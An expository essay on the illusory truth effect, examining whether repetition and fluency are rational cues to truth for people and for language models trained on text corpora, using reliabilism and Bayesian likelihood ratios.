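# Frequency and familiarity as cues to truth for people and language models

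## What does it mean to say that repetition is a cue to truth?

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before, whether or not it is true. Suppose a student hears in a quiz that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947 (the correct year is 1949). She doesn't know the year, but the statement seems plausible. When she hears it again a week later among other statements, it seems more likely to be right, even though she has learned nothing about Chinese history in between. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) use this statement to illustrate the effect in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, but they defend the habit of treating familiar statements as true, arguing that most statements people meet are true.

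So the student may not have reasoned badly. If the sentences she hears repeatedly are more often true than the rest, having heard one before is some evidence that it is true. The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from text in which some claims appear many thousands of times and others once or never.

### The 1977 experiment and its successors

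Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They chose plausible statements about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects that few students would know. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, quote two of them: that the wife of a Malaysian man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him, which counted as true, and that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies, which counted as false.

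The students did this on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements came back each time, and the other forty were new. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed where they were. The rise appeared for true and false statements alike. On average, then, the students moved from undecided to slightly inclined to believe. (Reber and Unkelbach describe the experiment as having forty statements and two sessions, but the original abstract gives sixty and three. Two phases are the usual form today: people first see some statements, then rate a list that mixes those with new ones.)

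*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an average effect of repetition on truth ratings of g = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Here g is the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, so repetition shifts a rating by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The estimate is corrected for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature. An earlier analysis of 51 studies gave values between 0.39 and 0.53, depending on the comparison.

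The average describes trivia better than news, because most of the pooled results come from trivia and similar statements. The effect was 0.41 for those statements and 0.17 for headlines. The effect was still 0.25 when more than a week had passed between the first exposure and the rating, so the student in the quiz is a realistic case.

Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect of repetition between true and false statements, and the share of true statements in an experiment's list did not detectably change the effect. People respond to repetition about equally whether or not it helps them judge the statements in that list.

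### Fluency and familiarity

Repetition can lead a person to believe a statement because she remembers hearing it before and treats the earlier occasion as support, much as she might treat a second witness. But the effect also appears when people do not recognise the statement. The usual explanation for those cases is processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth.

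Reber and Unkelbach review the evidence for this second route. In a 1992 experiment by Begg, Anas and Farinacci, participants learned that every statement in one speaker's voice was true and every statement in another's was false. Later they judged statements from the unreliable voice true more often than new statements. Apparently they had forgotten who said them, but the statements still felt easy to process. This result is not typical, however. When Ye and colleagues pooled the studies in which experimenters had signalled that a statement was false, people rated such statements slightly less true than new ones.

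Things other than repetition can make a statement easier to process, and these also raise belief. Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and found that they judged more of them true when the letters stood out strongly from the background. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people thought an aphorism truer when it rhymed, as in "birds of a feather flock together" compared with "birds of a feather flock conjointly". Legibility and rhyme have little to do with whether a statement is true, but people seem unable to tell one source of ease from another.

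Fluency and familiarity need separate names. Familiarity is the sense of having met something before, and people partly infer it from fluency, sometimes wrongly. Whittlesea and Williams had people read real words, pronounceable non-words such as "hension" and unpronounceable ones, and then asked which items they had seen earlier. People most often mistakenly said they had seen the pronounceable non-words. They expected these to be hard to read, were surprised to find them easy, and mistook that surprise for familiarity.

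Surprise seems to matter for truth ratings too. In *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder describe an experiment in which repeated statements got higher ratings than new ones when a list mixed the two, but not when each list held only one kind. So a sentence feels easy relative to its neighbours or to what the reader expected.

People can also learn to interpret ease differently. In a 2007 study, Unkelbach varied the colour contrast of statements and trained some participants on a set where every easy-to-read statement was false and every hard-to-read one was true. Afterwards they took ease as a sign of falsehood, even when it came from repetition instead of colour contrast. He concluded that people ordinarily associate ease with truth because they have learned, outside the laboratory, that the two go together.

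### Cue, criterion and ecological validity

The vocabulary for this kind of learning comes from Egon Brunswik, a mid-twentieth-century psychologist who studied perception. A judge uses something she can observe, the cue, to infer something she cannot observe directly, the criterion. For example, the image on the retina is flat, so people infer distance from cues such as overlap (a nearer object hides part of a farther one) and texture (surfaces look denser farther away). Overlap is a perfect guide to which object is nearer, but texture is only a fair one because things other than distance affect it. With repetition, the cue is familiarity or fluency, and the criterion is whether the statement is true. Hasher and colleagues called frequency a "criterion" for validity, but in Brunswik's terms it is a cue.

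Brunswik's *ecological validity* is the correlation between a cue and the criterion in the environment where the judge uses the cue. Suppose a person meets 100 familiar statements, of which 80 are true, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of which 50 are true. The correlation between familiarity and truth is then about 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Cue utilisation* is how much weight the person gives to familiarity. It ought to match ecological validity, and Unkelbach and Greifeneder reserve the word "bias" for cases where it does not.

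In the usual experiment, the experimenter picks true and false statements and decides which to repeat without regard to their truth, so the correlation between repetition and truth is zero by design. Such a study can measure cue utilisation, for which the evidence is strong, but not ecological validity. Reber and Unkelbach cite this design as one reason psychologists have so often classed the effect as an error. Finding out whether it is an error requires studying the statements people actually encounter.

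Ecological validity also has a more common meaning. Many psychologists call an experiment ecologically valid when it resembles everyday life, so that its results should carry over. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace how the term drifted from Brunswik's definition and find the newer sense too vague to be useful. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both senses and credits the newer one to Martin Orne. Only Brunswik's sense bears on whether repetition is evidence, and a realistic experiment can easily lack validity in that sense. For example, an experiment might show people real-looking headlines on their own phones, but if it repeats true and invented headlines equally often, familiarity in that experiment has an ecological validity of zero.

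### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words or parts of words. Developers train the model on a corpus that may run to trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. Throughout the corpus, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make that token slightly more probable. These adjustments are designed to reduce a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, which is about 0.11 if the probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1.

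The model's predictions therefore depend on how often each continuation appears in the corpus. Suppose the words "The capital of Turkey is" occur 100 times, followed 90 times by "Ankara" and 10 times by "Istanbul". If the model had only these sentences to fit, the probabilities with the lowest total penalty would be 0.9 and 0.1. Ankara is the right answer, but the procedure doesn't use that fact, so the model would favour Istanbul if the counts were reversed.

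Real models do more than store counts. They use the same internal numbers to process every sentence, so training on a page about embassies in Ankara can also raise the probability of the right answer. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on ratings by people or automatic checks, which can favour a correct answer over a common one. A finished chatbot's assertions therefore differ from what the raw frequencies would predict, and the size of the difference has to be measured.

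A model's nearest counterpart to fluency is log-probability, the logarithm of the probability it gives to a piece of text. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Sentences that resemble the corpus score high, but so do short sentences made of common words, whatever they assert. Similarly, a rhyme can make an aphorism seem true to people.

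### From the fact to the judgement

For both people and models, repetition connects a fact with a judgement in four steps, any of which can fail even when the others work. Writers put some facts (and some falsehoods) into text. Some of that text reaches a given reader or training corpus. That exposure leaves a trace, which is familiarity in a person and a changed probability in a model. The person or model then produces an answer.

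What people write may misrepresent how often things happen even if every sentence is accurate. Reber and Unkelbach cite work from 1978 in which Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that stomach cancer caused about five times as many deaths as homicide, but that the media covered homicide far more. A reader who relied on a correct count of news stories would wrongly conclude that homicide killed more people.

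Nobody reads a representative sample of all text, and developers of language models filter their training text, remove duplicate pages and include some sources more heavily than others. Because of this selection, a claim that is common in the world's text may be rare in what one person has read or one model was trained on.

Exposure also affects memory unevenly. Reports of homicide tend to be more vivid than reports of stomach cancer, so people might remember them more easily even if newspapers covered the two in proportion to the deaths from each. The experiments on fluency found that layout and rhyme also make statements easier to process, regardless of how often people have seen them.

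Finally, a person or model can misuse a reliable cue or sensibly ignore it. People often guess that a city they recognise is larger than one they don't, but Oppenheimer found that they discount recognition when they know it has another cause, such as Chernobyl's nuclear accident. Later training can likewise lead a language model to give a different answer from the one the corpus alone would favour.

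Brunswik called how well the whole chain works "achievement". *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of an observer guessing another person's age, where achievement is the match between the guess and the actual age. If each stage depends only on the one before it and the relations are linear, the correlation from end to end is the product of the correlations along the way. Four correlations of 0.8, each of which would count as strong in psychology, give an end-to-end correlation of 0.41.

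### Four kinds of frequency

People often talk about how frequent something is in text without saying what they are counting. Turkey is a good test case because Ankara is the capital, but Istanbul is larger and more famous.

| Kind of frequency | What one counts | Applied to Istanbul |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Occurrences of a string of letters | Every "Istanbul", but no "Constantinople" |
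| Entity frequency | Mentions of a thing under any name | Both names, and phrases such as "the old Ottoman capital" |
| Co-occurrence | Passages in which two things appear together | Every passage with Istanbul and the Turkish capital in it |
| Claim frequency | Assertions of one statement, in any wording | Only texts which assert that Istanbul is the capital |

Word counts can overstate or understate how often something is mentioned. A search for the country "turkey" also turns up recipes, and a search for "Istanbul" misses older books that use the earlier name. Entity frequency, which counts mentions of the thing itself, avoids both errors, but its ecological validity as a cue depends on the question. Istanbul very probably gets more mentions than Ankara, so someone who goes by mentions will correctly say that Istanbul is the larger city and wrongly say that it is the capital.

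Co-occurrence tracks a claim more closely but can still mislead. The sentence "Ankara replaced Istanbul as the capital of Turkey in 1923" pairs each city with the word "capital" once, though it presents only Ankara as the current capital. A travel site's warning that Istanbul is not the capital also raises Istanbul's co-occurrence count.

The argument for treating repetition as a cue to truth is that most statements people encounter are true. This argument concerns claim frequency, which is the hardest of the four kinds of frequency to measure. A simple search can count words, and a program that links names to things can count entities, but counting claims requires recognising the same assertion in different wordings and excluding denials, questions and fiction. Evidence about mentions or co-occurrence does not necessarily apply to claims.

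Laboratory experiments mostly don't separate the four counts, because repeating a whole sentence raises all of them at once. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between repeating a statement word for word and rewording it with the same meaning, although only 16 of their 366 results came from reworded repetitions. They also cite an argument by Udry and Barber that one statement does not make another seem truer if they connect the same things in incompatible ways. On that account, someone who has often read that Ankara is the capital of Turkey should not become more likely to believe that Istanbul is, however familiar both cities have become.

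## Does the argument that repeated claims are usually true justify believing them?

People who believe a statement because it feels familiar often have no other reason to believe it, since they have forgotten where they heard it and have never checked it. Reber and Unkelbach argue that their belief can still be justified, provided that most of the statements they have encountered are true. The argument combines a philosophical theory of justification with Bayes' theorem, the rule for calculating how probable something is given a piece of evidence.

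### Justification as reliability

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979 and developed in a 1986 book, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Eyesight and good reasoning are such processes, but wishful thinking and guesswork are not. Justification depends on the process's *truth ratio*, the share of the resulting beliefs that are true. For a cue such as fluency, the truth ratio is the share of statements with that cue that are true.

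Goldman required a high truth ratio but didn't fix a number. Reber and Unkelbach require only that it be above chance, which for true-or-false judgements means above 50%. This is a weak reading of reliabilism, since someone whose familiar beliefs were true 55% of the time would meet the standard while being wrong nearly half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold well above one half, without giving an exact figure.

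Some philosophers object to using reliability as the standard for justification. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to count this belief as justified, although Norman could give no reason for it, and a person who trusts a feeling of ease is in much the same position. Goldman later replied that people judge such cases by comparing them with processes they already trust or distrust, and that clairvoyance resembles ones they distrust. Most people trust memory, but they might be less willing to trust a feeling of ease once they learned that clear print can cause it.

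Reber and Unkelbach also distinguish between whether a belief is justified and whether it is useful. A woman at risk of heart disease might be better off believing that she is not, because worry could raise her blood pressure, but this benefit is not evidence that she is safe. Similarly, trusting familiar statements may be quick and comfortable, but that is not evidence that they are true.

### From fluency to truth

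The calculation covers only statements that a person has met before. Some of them have become fluent through repetition, and Bayes' theorem gives the share of those that are true:

p(true | fluent) = p(fluent | true) × p(true) ÷ [p(fluent | true) × p(true) + p(fluent | false) × p(false)]

Here p(true) is the *base rate*, the share of true statements among those she has encountered, and p(fluent | true) is the probability that a true statement has become fluent.

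Reber and Unkelbach then assume that true and false statements become fluent equally often, because hearing a statement makes it easier to process whether or not it is true, as long as the listener doesn't know which it is. The fluency terms then cancel, and p(true | fluent) equals p(true). Suppose a person has met 900 true statements and 100 false ones, and half of each group has become fluent. Of her 500 fluent statements, 450 are true, which is 90%, the same as the base rate. Fluency therefore passes the 50% test whenever more than half of the statements she has met are true.

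People do not believe every fluent statement, so Reber and Unkelbach also estimate how accurate they would be. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged 120 difficult statements, having seen half of them 30 minutes earlier. They judged the repeated statements true 58.7% of the time. Reber and Unkelbach round this to 60%, suppose that 90% of fluent statements are true, and assume that people accept true and false ones at the same rate. For 100 fluent statements, the result is:

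| | Actually true | Actually false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged true | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Judged false | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The person is right about the 54 true statements she accepts and the 4 false ones she rejects, so her accuracy is 0.58. More generally, if a share *p* of fluent statements is true and she accepts a share *q* of them, her accuracy is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This equals ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), so she does better than chance whenever *p* and *q* are both above one half.

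Reber and Unkelbach list several simplifications in the calculation. One is that a statement is as fluent after one repetition as after many, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, found that truth ratings keep rising with further repetitions, by smaller and smaller amounts. Another is that accepting a falsehood is as bad as rejecting a truth. This is reasonable for scoring a quiz, but wrongly believing that a mushroom is edible is a much worse mistake than wrongly doubting it.

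### A cue that adds nothing to the base rate

If 90% of fluent statements are true, a person who believed all of them would be right 90% of the time instead of 58%. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that a rational judge might do this. They reply that people tend to match probabilities, so when one answer is right 75% of the time, people choose it about 75% of the time instead of always. But someone who accepted 90% of these statements at random would be right only 82% of the time, which is still worse than believing all of them.

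A more serious problem is that fluency contributes nothing to this success. In the example with 1,000 statements, 450 of the 500 that did not become fluent are also true, so knowing that a statement is fluent does not change the chance that it is true.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a cue supports a statement's truth by dividing the cue's probability when a statement is true by its probability when a statement is false. If true and false statements are equally likely to become fluent, the ratio is 1 and fluency is no evidence of truth. Its ecological validity is then zero among the statements the person has encountered. Reber and Unkelbach nevertheless describe the relation they defend as a positive ecological correlation. They seem to be treating a high truth ratio as a correlation.

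The illusory truth effect is a difference in belief between repeated and new statements. A high base rate of true statements is a reason to believe statements in general, including those a person is hearing for the first time. In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh report that people lean towards "true" even for ambiguous claims they have never seen, by an average of 0.30 points from the middle of a six-point scale. They attribute this to the base rate of truth in daily life and treat fluency as a separate cue. Reber and Unkelbach's calculation supports this general lean towards belief, but believing repeated statements more than new ones is justified only if the likelihood ratio is above 1.

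*Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (Adler, 2005) illustrates the same problem with a factory where exactly one in every thousand widgets is defective. Smith stamps every widget "OK" while playing a video game, and he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget carefully with a detector, but because of human error and other interference she is right only 997 times in 1,000. Smith has the better truth ratio, but he would stamp a widget "OK" even if it were defective. Adler concludes that Jones can know that a particular widget is sound, but Smith cannot. Smith is entitled to be at most 99.9% confident that it is.

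If true and false statements become fluent equally often, a person who believes whatever is familiar is in Smith's position. She may usually be right, but she would have believed false statements just as readily.

### A cue that is informative but usually wrong

A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper proposed a case where most fluent statements are false. The reviewer counted all possible statements, including those nobody has ever made, and supposed that one in a thousand is true. In this case, a third of the true statements become fluent, but only one in a thousand of the false ones do. With three million possible statements, 3,000 are true and 1,000 of those become fluent. Of the 2,997,000 false statements, 2,997 become fluent, so only about a quarter of the fluent statements are true.

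Someone who believed every fluent statement here would be wrong three times out of four, so fluency would fail even the weak 50% test. Yet fluency is still extremely informative, with a likelihood ratio of 333 that raises a statement's chance of being true from 0.1% to 25%. A person deciding which statements to check would do very well to start with the fluent ones.

Both calculations follow from the same rule about odds (the chance that a statement is true divided by the chance that it is false). The odds for a fluent statement are the odds for any statement multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the reviewer's case, this raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:3. A cue passes the 50% test if its likelihood ratio is greater than the number of false statements for each true one. A cue with no information therefore passes when most statements are true, and a very good cue can fail when almost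 all are false.

Jones's detector has the same difficulty. Suppose it misreads 3 in 1,000 sound widgets and 3 in 1,000 defective ones. When it reads "defect", the widget is defective only about a quarter of the time, because there are so many sound widgets that they set off most of the alarms. Adler resists this use of her error rate, since he attributes the errors to outside interference with a sound method. Adler also describes a third worker, Brown, who combines the detector's reading with the known rate of defects. When the detector reads "OK", Brown can be 99.9997% sure that the widget is sound, which is better than either Smith or Jones can do.

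Reber and Unkelbach reply to their reviewer that the statements that matter to a person are the ones she has actually encountered. They concede that their result depends heavily on counting only those statements. This choice also hides a large assumption. If one possible statement in a thousand is true, but 90% of the statements that reach a person are true, then any given true statement must be about 9,000 times as likely to reach her as any given false one. All the evidence for a statement's truth then comes from its having reached her, so once the calculation is restricted to statements that did, fluency adds no evidence.

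### Reasons to expect that true claims are repeated more

Fluency would be useful evidence of truth if true statements were repeated more often than false ones, and Reber and Unkelbach give three reasons to think they are. They consider it cautious to assume that true and false statements are equally fluent, because any greater fluency for true statements would make fluency a better cue.

Their main reason is that a question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones. The Great Pyramid has one height, which they give as 138.75 metres, but a writer could give many wrong figures. Brashier and Marsh similarly suggest that people hear Buenos Aires called the capital of Argentina more often than La Paz, Lima or Montevideo.

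Repetition can be a good cue to truth even when most statements are false. Suppose 100 people name the capital of Argentina, and 30 say Buenos Aires while the other 70 split evenly among ten wrong cities. Most of the answers are false, so believing all of them would be a bad policy. But each wrong city comes up only 7 times, so someone who chose the most frequent answer would be right.

The argument requires errors to be spread across different wrong answers. If 40 of the 70 mistaken people said La Paz, the most frequent answer would be wrong. Reber and Unkelbach allow for this when they say that the truth should prevail unless a specific falsehood is established. Many falsehoods are established. Brashier and Marsh mention the beliefs that a camel's hump stores water (it stores fat) and that Einstein failed mathematics at school.

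The cue must also distinguish the true answer from false alternatives, and a feeling of ease may not do so. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that a statement can become fluent because a person has read similar ones, which helps if people state the same truth in different words. But a false statement such as "The capital of Argentina is Lima" is also similar to the true version. Brashier and Marsh describe an experiment in which people read statements such as "Crocodiles sleep with their eyes open" and, a week later, found direct contradictions of them more believable than new statements. Repeating a truth could therefore make some falsehoods feel easier to process too, which would bring the likelihood ratio back towards 1.

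The second reason is that speakers generally try to tell the truth. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on listeners expecting this, so they are entitled to assume that speakers believe what they say. But honest speakers make mistakes, and people repeat some claims more than others. Brashier and Marsh cite a Twitter study which found that falsehoods were 70% more likely than truths to be retweeted.

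Grice's principle also applies only when someone is asserting something. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, point out that a statement in a true-or-false quiz is there to test the reader, so reading it is no reason to believe it. In their first experiment (378 participants after exclusions), some people read false statements in such a quiz, including one that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. These people later gave somewhat lower ratings to true statements that conflicted with the false ones, such as that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003.

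Familiarity can't easily explain that fall, because it should raise ratings. The effect was barely distinguishable from zero in the first experiment but clearer in a second. If it is real, a false statement can damage beliefs about other things. Reber and Unkelbach's calculation leaves out any such harm because it scores each judgement separately.

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, build a formal model that combines the numbers of possible true and false statements with the credibility of the source. They show that it is rational to believe a statement more when it is repeated if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. If the source never made errors, hearing the statement once would be enough. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 participants, repetition had a smaller effect on people who saw mostly false headlines. Repetition is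 evidence of truth in their model, unlike under the assumption of equal fluency, but only if the source deserves some trust.

Reber and Unkelbach's third reason is coherence. True statements must be consistent with one another, so an inconsistent set must contain a falsehood. For example, if Venus is the second planet from the Sun and the Earth is the third, then Venus must be closer to the Sun. They cite experiments in which people found groups of three related words easier to process than unrelated groups, even when they hadn't noticed the relation. If people also find coherent statements easier to process, then difficulty might be a sign that something is wrong. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because a consistent set of statements can be entirely false, as in a well-plotted novel.

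### When true claims become fluent twice as often

Suppose these reasons are good enough that 60% of true statements become fluent but only 30% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2. What this does for the truth ratio depends on the base rate:

| Example | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Truth ratio of fluent statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and Unkelbach's example | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
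| Their reviewer's example | 0.001 | 333 | 0.25 |
| Twice as often, statements mostly true | 0.90 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Twice as often, half of statements true | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Twice as often, statements mostly false | 0.20 | 2 | 0.33 |

When half of the statements are true, a person who believes the fluent ones and rejects the rest is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% if she believes everything. When 90% are true, the same policy is right only 61% of the time, compared with 90% for believing everything, because about 84% of the statements that are not fluent are true and rejecting them is usually a mistake. When most statements are true, fluency therefore justifies somewhat more confidence in familiar statements but doesn't justify disbelieving new ones. Reber and Unkelbach similarly say that their defence of believing familiar statements doesn't justify disbelieving unfamiliar ones.

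Ease is a weaker cue to truth when it has causes other than repetition. Suppose half of the statements that repetition has not made fluent feel easy anyway, because of clear print or simple wording. Then 80% of true statements and 65% of false ones feel easy, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.2.

Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl accept in *About swift defaults and sophisticated safety nets* that people often mistake the cause of a feeling of ease, but they argue that this does less harm outside the laboratory. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people wrongly judged that more English words begin with "r" than have "r" as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. But most consonants really are more common as the first letter than as the third, so for those letters the same mistake about the cause would have led to the right answer. Clear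 print could likewise be some guide to truth if careful publishers also tended to print clearly, which is a separate empirical question.

### Which statements count in the base rate?

Reber and Unkelbach have no direct measurement of how many of the statements people encounter are true. They cite evidence about encyclopedias, including a study of cancer information that found inaccuracies in fewer than 2% of cases on both Wikipedia and a professionally reviewed database. They acknowledge that this is a narrow set of statements. Most people get much of what they hear from conversation, advertising and the news, and Reber and Unkelbach name marketing and political campaigns as exceptions.

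Even if most of the statements a person meets are true, the ones she judges by familiarity may not be. Suppose she has met 900 statements about everyday matters, such as when a shop closes, of which 97% are true, and 100 disputed claims about health, of which 40% are true. About 91% of all these statements are true. But she already knows how to judge most of the everyday ones, and is likely to rely on familiarity for the health claims. She would usually be wrong to believe a familiar health claim, unless familiarity separated the true ones from the false ones.

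Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. A person who sees a maple tree through her window is using perception, vision, and vision on a sunny afternoon, and each of these processes produces a different proportion of true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposed solutions, including classifying a process by the psychological steps that cause the belief, or by how ordinary people would describe it. Neither settles the matter for familiarity, because the same feeling of ease might accompany a shop's opening hours and a rumour about vaccines, which come from very different sets of statements.

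The share of true statements also depends on whether one counts encounters or distinct statements. If a person hears one true statement 90 times and ten false statements once each, 90% of her encounters are with a true statement, but only one of the eleven statements is true. Reber and Unkelbach refer to the share of statements a person has encountered, which suggests that each statement counts once, but their argument from the frequency of the single true version depends on counting encounters.

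### Does fluency follow truth or belief?

The assumption of equal fluency may itself be wrong. In 2010, Reber and Unkelbach mentioned that false statements might be harder to process because they fit less well with what a person already knows, but they had no evidence for this. Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues later tested the idea in five experiments with 712 participants (*Truth feels easy*, 2021). In the first, people judged true statements easier to read than false ones. A larger replication found the same for statements whose truth people knew, but not for statements whose truth they did not know. In other experiments, people found correct calculations easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. The final experiment found an effect of truth that did not depend on how familiar the statements were.

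Nahon and colleagues conclude that fluency is associated with what people believe to be true, not with what is true. This weakens the case for relying on fluency, because people most need a cue when they don't know the answer. Similarly, the students' judgements of difficult statements in Unkelbach and Stahl's experiment did not depend on whether the statements were true. But researchers choose obscure statements so that participants won't know the answers, and participants have probably met few of these statements before. Neither result can therefore settle whether people meet true statements more often than false ones in daily life.

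If a person's false beliefs also feel easy, she will learn to trust fluency from them as well as from her true ones. This weakens the defence that people learned to trust fluency from experience. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she concludes that the gauge is accurate, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. A person who tests her sense of familiarity only against her own beliefs makes the same mistake. She needs an independent check, such as looking things up.

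### When the reader is a language model

Much of the argument is about text and the people who produce it, so parts of it can apply to a language model and its training corpus. One can measure the truth ratio of a model's answers without deciding whether the model believes or feels anything. The 50% threshold is less useful, because it suits statements that are either true or false, while a question such as what year the People's Republic of China was founded has dozens of plausible answers. A model that answered 20% of such questions correctly would be well above chance but still a poor source.

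The assumption of equal fluency does not carry over to language models. The log-probability of a continuation depends on how common it is in the corpus, so the likelihood ratio depends on whether writers state truths more often than competing falsehoods. Researchers have to measure that ratio.

A model may have one advantage over a person. After the words "The capital of Argentina is", the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the right answer lowers the combined probability of all the others. The crocodile experiment suggests that in people, when a statement becomes easier to process, its contradiction can become easier too.

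The base rate of true claims is harder to interpret for a corpus than for a person. It depends partly on which sources the developers choose, and Wikipedia's accuracy is evidence about only a small part of the corpus. Training also responds to each occurrence of a claim, so a model could learn mostly true answers from a corpus with far more distinct false claims than true ones, if the true ones appeared often enough.

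Grice's principle applies only to assertions, and a corpus may also include novels, exam questions with wrong options and pages that list popular myths to correct them. The training procedure doesn't separate these from assertions, but a model can still learn some of the difference from context, because phrases such as "it is a myth that" tend to precede falsehoods. So even if most assertions are true, it doesn't follow that most statement-like text in a corpus is true.

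The argument from one truth and many falsehoods carries over best to language models, because it depends on how writers' errors are spread across different answers and does not require most statements to be true. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 people name Buenos Aires and 7 name each of ten other cities. If a model learned exactly those proportions, a program that always took its most probable answer would be right every time, while one that picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would be right only 30% of the time. People lose accuracy in the same way when they match probabilities. The loss comes from how the program uses the cue, since the corpus is identical in both cases.

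Reber and Unkelbach restrict their argument to statements already encountered, and of their premises this one fits language models worst. A model can produce a sentence that appears nowhere in its corpus, such as one giving the birthplace of an obscure chemist. The share of true statements in the corpus is then little help in judging whether the sentence is true. The reviewer's calculation is a better guide to such cases. Nearly all the towns the model could name are wrong, so even a cue that raised the right town's chances several hundredfold might leave the answer more likely false than true.

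## How much evidence does one more repetition add?

Several web pages give the birthplace of an obscure nineteenth-century chemist, and more of them name Lyon than Dijon. How strongly this favors Lyon depends on how often such pages are right, which wrong answers they tend to give, and whether the writers copied one another.

### The value of one mention

Suppose ten towns could be the birthplace and a reader has no reason to favour any of them in advance. Each page names the right town with probability *p*. When a page is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the *m* wrong towns (here *m* is 9).

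If the chemist was born in Lyon, a page names Lyon with probability *p*. If he was born in Dijon, a page names Lyon only by mistake, with probability (1 − *p*)/*m*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a single mention of Lyon, compared with Dijon:

*pm* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A mention of Dijon divides the odds by the same amount, so it cancels a mention of Lyon. A page that names Nancy doesn't change the odds, because that error is equally likely whether the answer is Lyon or Dijon. If the pages are independent, the ratios multiply, and the odds of Lyon over Dijon are [*pm* ÷ (1 − *p*)] raised to the power of the number of mentions of Lyon minus the number of mentions of Dijon.

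With *p* = 0.4 and *m* = 9, the factor is 6. A lead of three mentions then gives odds of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1, even though each page is more likely to be wrong than right. These odds compare only two towns. If Lyon leads each of the nine other towns by three mentions, the probability that Lyon is correct is 216/225, or 96%.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, derive the same factor for choosing among databases and websites that disagree. They call a source "good" if it is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, so *p* must be above 1/(*m* + 1). With nine wrong towns, any page that is right more than 10% of the time counts as good.

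Their version also allows some sources to be more accurate than others. In one example, three sources name three different employers for the same researcher, and there are five possible wrong answers. The sources are right 97%, 60% and 40% of the time, so their factors are about 162, 7.5 and 3.3. The first source's answer has a probability of about 92%, although each answer has one vote. Five independent sources as weak as the third would have to agree to outweigh the first.

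Under the formula, only the lead matters, so 103 mentions against 100 should be as convincing as three against none. But if the assumptions were right, the true town would get about six times as many mentions as any other, and a split of 103 to 100 would almost never happen. A reader who finds one should doubt the assumptions before trusting the figure of 216.

### When mistakes fall on the same answer

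The assumption most likely to fail is that errors spread evenly. People who don't know the capital of Turkey are far more likely to guess Istanbul than Konya. In the extreme case, all errors fall on one wrong answer, so *m* is 1. With *p* still at 0.4, the factor drops to 2/3, and a lead of three gives odds of 8 to 27, so the answer with more mentions is probably wrong.

Between these extremes, how much evidence one more repetition adds depends on the share of errors that would give the repeated answer if its rival were true. The table covers the case where this share is the same for both answers and pages are right 40% of the time.

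| Share of errors falling on the one rival | Factor for each net mention | Odds from a lead of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 (spread evenly over nine) | 6 | 216 to 1 |
| 1/4 | 2.7 | 19 to 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.3 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.3 to 1 |

Repetition loses most of its value as evidence well before all errors give the same wrong answer. When half of them do, a lead of three mentions is weaker evidence than a single mention is when errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers.

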